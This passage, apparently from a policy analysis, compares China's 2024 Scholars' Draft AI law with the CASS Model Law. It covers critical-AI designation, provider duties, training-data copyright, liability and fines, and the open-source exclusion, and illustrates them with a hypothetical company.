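Six of the seven drafters gave their reasons in a 2024 symposium in Beihang University's journal, which also carried Zhou Hui's defence of the negative list. Zhang Linghan described China as a "leading chaser" in AI and argued that for such a country "not developing is the greatest insecurity", a line she took from a news report on Premier Li Qiang. Cheng Ying feared that uniform regulation would slow China's effort to catch up. Zhao Jingwu, writing with a colleague, argued that the law's first aim should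 be to promote innovation and complained that scholars often overlook this.

### Which AI counts as critical

Article 50 covers:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the networks behind power or finance
- AI that significantly affects personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and scale of use
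- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

The draft has no figures for the "certain level", and it is unclear whether a model must reach it on all three measures. If it must, a model that nobody uses yet could not count as critical, however large. Zhang's essay refers instead to a level of *capability*, which would be harder to measure but closer to what worries people about large models.

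Article 61 grades AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it might do. Unlike the negative-list test in Model Law 1.0, it doesn't tie that harm to attack, tampering or illegal use. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects women would therefore fit more easily under Article 61, although officials would still have to decide that being denied a job this way is a serious matter of dignity or a similar right.

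The authorities identify critical AI and announce the results. Once a provider receives notice, it has 7 working days to file on a national platform, and the authority then has 30 working days to record the filing or request more material. The draft sets no deadline for the identification and no procedure of its own for contesting it.

The draft makes only the filing depend on the notice of designation, although Wang and colleagues read it as imposing the extra duties only after designation. Article 51 also requires companies to plan and build security measures alongside the critical AI, which a developer cannot do if it learns of the designation after launch. A large developer would therefore be wise to assume its next model will be critical.

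Zhou Hui complains that vague risk grades make it hard for companies to plan, and the same complaint applies to "a certain level". Zhang answers that officials can adjust the standards as technology changes, and so avoid treating all AI alike. Both teams let regulators decide where to draw the line. Companies could at least read a negative list before they start work, but a wrong guess would disrupt them less under the Scholars' Draft, because a newly designated provider doesn't have to stop its service while it files.

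### What designation adds

Articles 41 to 48 apply to ordinary AI too, so Cheng overstated when telling Global Times that the proposal "only focuses on regulating key AI". Before release, developers and providers must assess the risk of bias, the effects on the public and individuals, and whether their protective measures are good enough. They must also check that any required ethics review has taken place. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone, and must keep the report for three years, but they don't have to send it to the authorities.

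| Subject | All AI | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Only where other rules require it | Within 7 working days of notice |
| Risk assessment | Before release and after significant changes | Also at least once a year, with a report to the authorities |
| Staff | No special office | A security office and a named person in charge, with public contact details |
| Disclosure | Known limits and potential risks explained to users | Also continuous monitoring, and disclosure of risks as the company finds them |
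| Incidents | Immediate action, and a report if the incident is major | An emergency plan, and a report of any security incident |
| Official checks | General supervision | Also regular assessments, random inspections and emergency drills |

A developer or provider of critical AI that merges, splits or dissolves must report this and deal with the AI as the authorities require, so a failing company could not quietly sell its model. Model Law 1.0 requires foundation model developers of any size to set up a supervisory body of outsiders, but the 2024 Scholars' Draft does not.

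The Scholars' Draft gives users and workers stronger rights than the first CASS draft, Model Law 1.0, which would let users demand an explanation and complain about a bad one. Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft also lets people whose interests an AI may significantly affect reject a decision made solely by AI and have it redone with a human involved. Article 37 forbids employers to punish or dismiss workers on the basis of AI alone.

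The Scholars' Draft would also have insurers do some of the supervising. The state would encourage companies to insure their AI. Under Article 44, an insurer could inspect a customer's safety if the contract allows it, and could raise the premium or end the contract if the customer neglects safety. The CSET translation has companies maintain the safety of "insurance policyholders", but Yang Jianjun's essay in the symposium uses the term 保险标的, the thing insured, which makes much more sense.

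### Rules for particular uses and for general AI

Articles 69 to 76 add rules for eight uses, whether or not the AI is critical. Government agencies, courts and doctors may treat an AI's decision only as a reference. News services that use AI must review content before release, and providers of social media bots must control how much the bots publish and check the quality of the content. A company that wants to identify people by face or fingerprint needs a specific purpose and must prefer another method that would do the same job. Self-driving vehicles need permits for testing and operation, and their makers may not let them discriminate unreasonably between other road users in an emergency. Social credit scoring is legal as long as it does not infringe rights such as equal access to public services.

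Yang would go further than the draft he co-wrote. In his essay he called for a ban on using biometric data to make certain evaluations of people. He also called for the law to prevent social scoring of individuals and emotion detection at work and in education. Cheng would rather leave road testing and liability for medical AI to separate laws for those industries. Zheng Zhifeng defended the chapter as a compromise in which the general law settles typical problems and leaves gaps for later laws to fill.

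Article 77 covers developers of *general AI*, which the draft defines as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in several fields. These developers must use *value alignment* (making a system act in line with human values) and other technical means to keep it safe. They must also assess its safety regularly, in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities.

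The CSET translation uses "AGI" in this article, which suggests a future machine with human-like intelligence. According to the translation's own note, "general AI" is the better term, because the definition does not require human-like thinking. A present-day chatbot that writes code and answers medical questions could well qualify. Its developer would have to report to the authorities even if the model had never been designated as critical. The draft does not specify which values count or how to test for them, so officials would have to write standards before they could enforce much of this article.

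### Existing ministries under a coordinator

The CASS Model Law provides for a single National AI Office. The Scholars' Draft instead leaves supervision with existing ministries, each in its own field (Article 59), and adds a national coordinating mechanism (Article 58).

Cheng's position is closer to the CASS team's than the two texts suggest. At the symposium, she cited a British government paper on how hard it is to fit general-purpose models into any one regulator's remit, and wanted the law to leave room for later reorganisation. Companies had told researchers that model evaluations and ethics reviews overlap, and Cheng called for a unified system. The coordinating mechanism could reduce the overlap, because its tasks include working with the ministries on standards for ethics reviews and critical AI. The draft does not settle which ministry would decide whether a hospital's language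 model is critical, though health, industry and internet regulators could all claim an interest.

### Training data

Article 24 lets a developer train a model on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use:

- differs from the material's original purpose or function
- does not affect its normal use
- does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests

Cheng wrote in the symposium that such a rule is needed because Chinese developers train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and copyright keeps them from using commercial collections and academic databases in China.

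A developer could argue that a novel exists for people to read, while training only extracts patterns from it. The novelist could answer that the finished model writes competing novels, so many cases might depend on the last condition. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously, which would be awkward with millions of web pages unless officials accepted a list of datasets. Version 3.0 of the Model Law later restricted its own permission for training to open-source models and let creators opt out, but Article 24 has neither restriction.

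### Compensation and fines

For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes a provider pay for harm if it has failed to meet its duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. Wang and colleagues describe this as fault-based liability for general AI and presumed fault for critical AI. That is broadly right, but they apply the presumption to "developers", while Article 85 names only providers.

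In DigiChina's translation, Model Law 1.0 presumes fault only where the company has also failed to meet its duties. The Scholars' Draft has no such condition for critical AI, so an injured person would have an easier case. Even for ordinary AI, the Scholars' Draft is not obviously gentler on companies, because a breach of duty is enough to make them liable, whereas Model Law 1.0 would still let a company escape liability by proving that it was not at fault.

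Article 89 adds punitive damages in serious cases where someone knew of a significant safety risk and did not act. Providers get some protection when a user does the harm, for example by generating defamatory images. After a complaint with initial evidence, the provider must warn the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. A provider that delays shares liability for the additional damage, and one that already knew or should have known shares liability with the user from the start. Cheng argued for such a rule on the grounds that service providers have only weak control over what AI produces.

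The general fines match those in Model Law 1.0, except that in serious cases a company could be fined up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue, instead of 4%. The authorities could also temporarily bar responsible managers from senior posts. They could fine organisations that use AI illegally, whereas the general penalties in Model Law 1.0 cover only developers and providers. Companies with a working compliance system could get a reduced penalty or none if they also cooperated, corrected the problem and accepted punishment.

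### The example company

The example company could start training its language model without a permit, and could use copyrighted books if it met the conditions in Article 24. Because the model can do many things, the company would probably have to align it with human values and report safety assessments as a developer of general AI. Before opening the app, it would carry out the risk assessment required of everyone.

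The company might still have to wait for officials before launch. Article 53 leaves other filing requirements in place, including the one in the existing rules on generative AI. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, report that regulators treat this filing more like a permit, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied that the model is safe. The absence of a permit requirement in the Scholars' Draft would therefore help the company more during training than at launch.

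Suppose the app becomes popular and officials designate the model as critical AI. The company files within 7 working days, sets up a security office, names the person in charge and prepares an emergency plan. It then reports a risk assessment at least once a year. If the app harms someone, the company has to prove it was not at fault. For a serious violation, the 5% limit comes to RMB 100 million, compared with RMB 80 million under Model Law 1.0.

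### Free and open-source AI

The company's duties are much less clear if it releases the model's weights for free. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law, along with scientific research and personal or family use.

Article 90 has a narrower exception for open-source models. Someone who builds a product on a foundation model and breaks the law with it is liable. The model's provider shares the liability if it knew or should have known and did nothing, unless the model is open-source. If Article 95 already removed free models from the law, this exception would matter only for open-source models offered for a fee.

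The draft has no rule for a free open model that is also large enough to be critical AI. On a literal reading, the exclusion for free open models applies, because a law that does not cover a model cannot make it critical. The company would then have no duty under this law to assess the released model, prepare for emergencies or ensure value alignment. That would be strange, since the company cannot recall the model. Other laws would still apply, including ordinary civil liability.

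Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, described a more sensible exclusion in the symposium. He would exempt *providing* AI free and open-source, arguing that the provider can hardly control what others do with it. He would still regulate development when the product reaches other people, exempting only pure research so that university laboratories need not carry out risk assessments. Under this approach, the example company would keep its duties as a developer, such as checking its training data and aligning the model. Han's argument about control is a good reason to spare the company from policing strangers, but not from testing the model first.

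His wording would also deal with the company's paid app. Article 95 excludes a kind of AI, not an activity, so the company might argue that the app is also outside the law because it runs on an open-source model. Model Law 2.0, as Zhou Hui describes it, avoids most of these problems because it reduces or waives liability for providers of free open-source AI only under certain conditions.

### Is the Scholars' Draft more flexible?

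Wang and colleagues contrast a flexible, tiered Scholars' Draft with a centralised, precautionary Model Law. "Centralised" is fair, given the National AI Office, and requiring a permit before research is highly precautionary. But both drafts are tiered, because the Model Law's negative list also creates a tier with heavier duties. McLellan and colleagues, lawyers who worked on neither draft, describe both as layered and risk-based.

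At least four of the comparison's five authors are also credited on Zhou and colleagues' Model Law 3.0, and the "Wang, Wei" listed there is probably the fifth, Wayne Wei Wang. Their paper compares the Scholars' Draft with version 2.0, and a credit on version 3.0 does not show that they worked on 2.0. Loyalty to CASS would not explain their labels anyway, because the paper recommends flexibility and attributes it to the Scholars' Draft.

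The Scholars' Draft is stricter than Model Law 1.0 on several points that the labels obscure. Its maximum fine is higher for large companies, users can also be fined, and victims of critical AI have less to prove. It requires a risk assessment of critical AI every year, whereas Model Law 1.0 requires a compliance audit every two years, but for every provider. The draft is also less flexible than Cheng wanted. She proposed simpler filing and lighter duties for small firms, because equal rules favour large ones. The draft offers small firms computing power and public data but does not exempt them from any requirements.

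Foreign firms would do better under the Scholars' Draft than under Model Law 1.0. Xu Xiaoben, the seventh drafter, told Global Times that the Scholars' Draft adds no obligations for them beyond existing rules on foreign investment. To get a permit under Model Law 1.0, a firm must have a Chinese citizen in charge.

For ordinary AI, the CASS team had moved closer to the Scholars' Draft by April 2024. Zhou wrote in the symposium that under version 2.0, a provider outside the negative list has to file only once it reaches a certain number of users, and a company that only does research and development does not have to file. The two teams remained furthest apart on the riskiest systems, which a company would need a permit to begin training under the Model Law but not under the Scholars' Draft.
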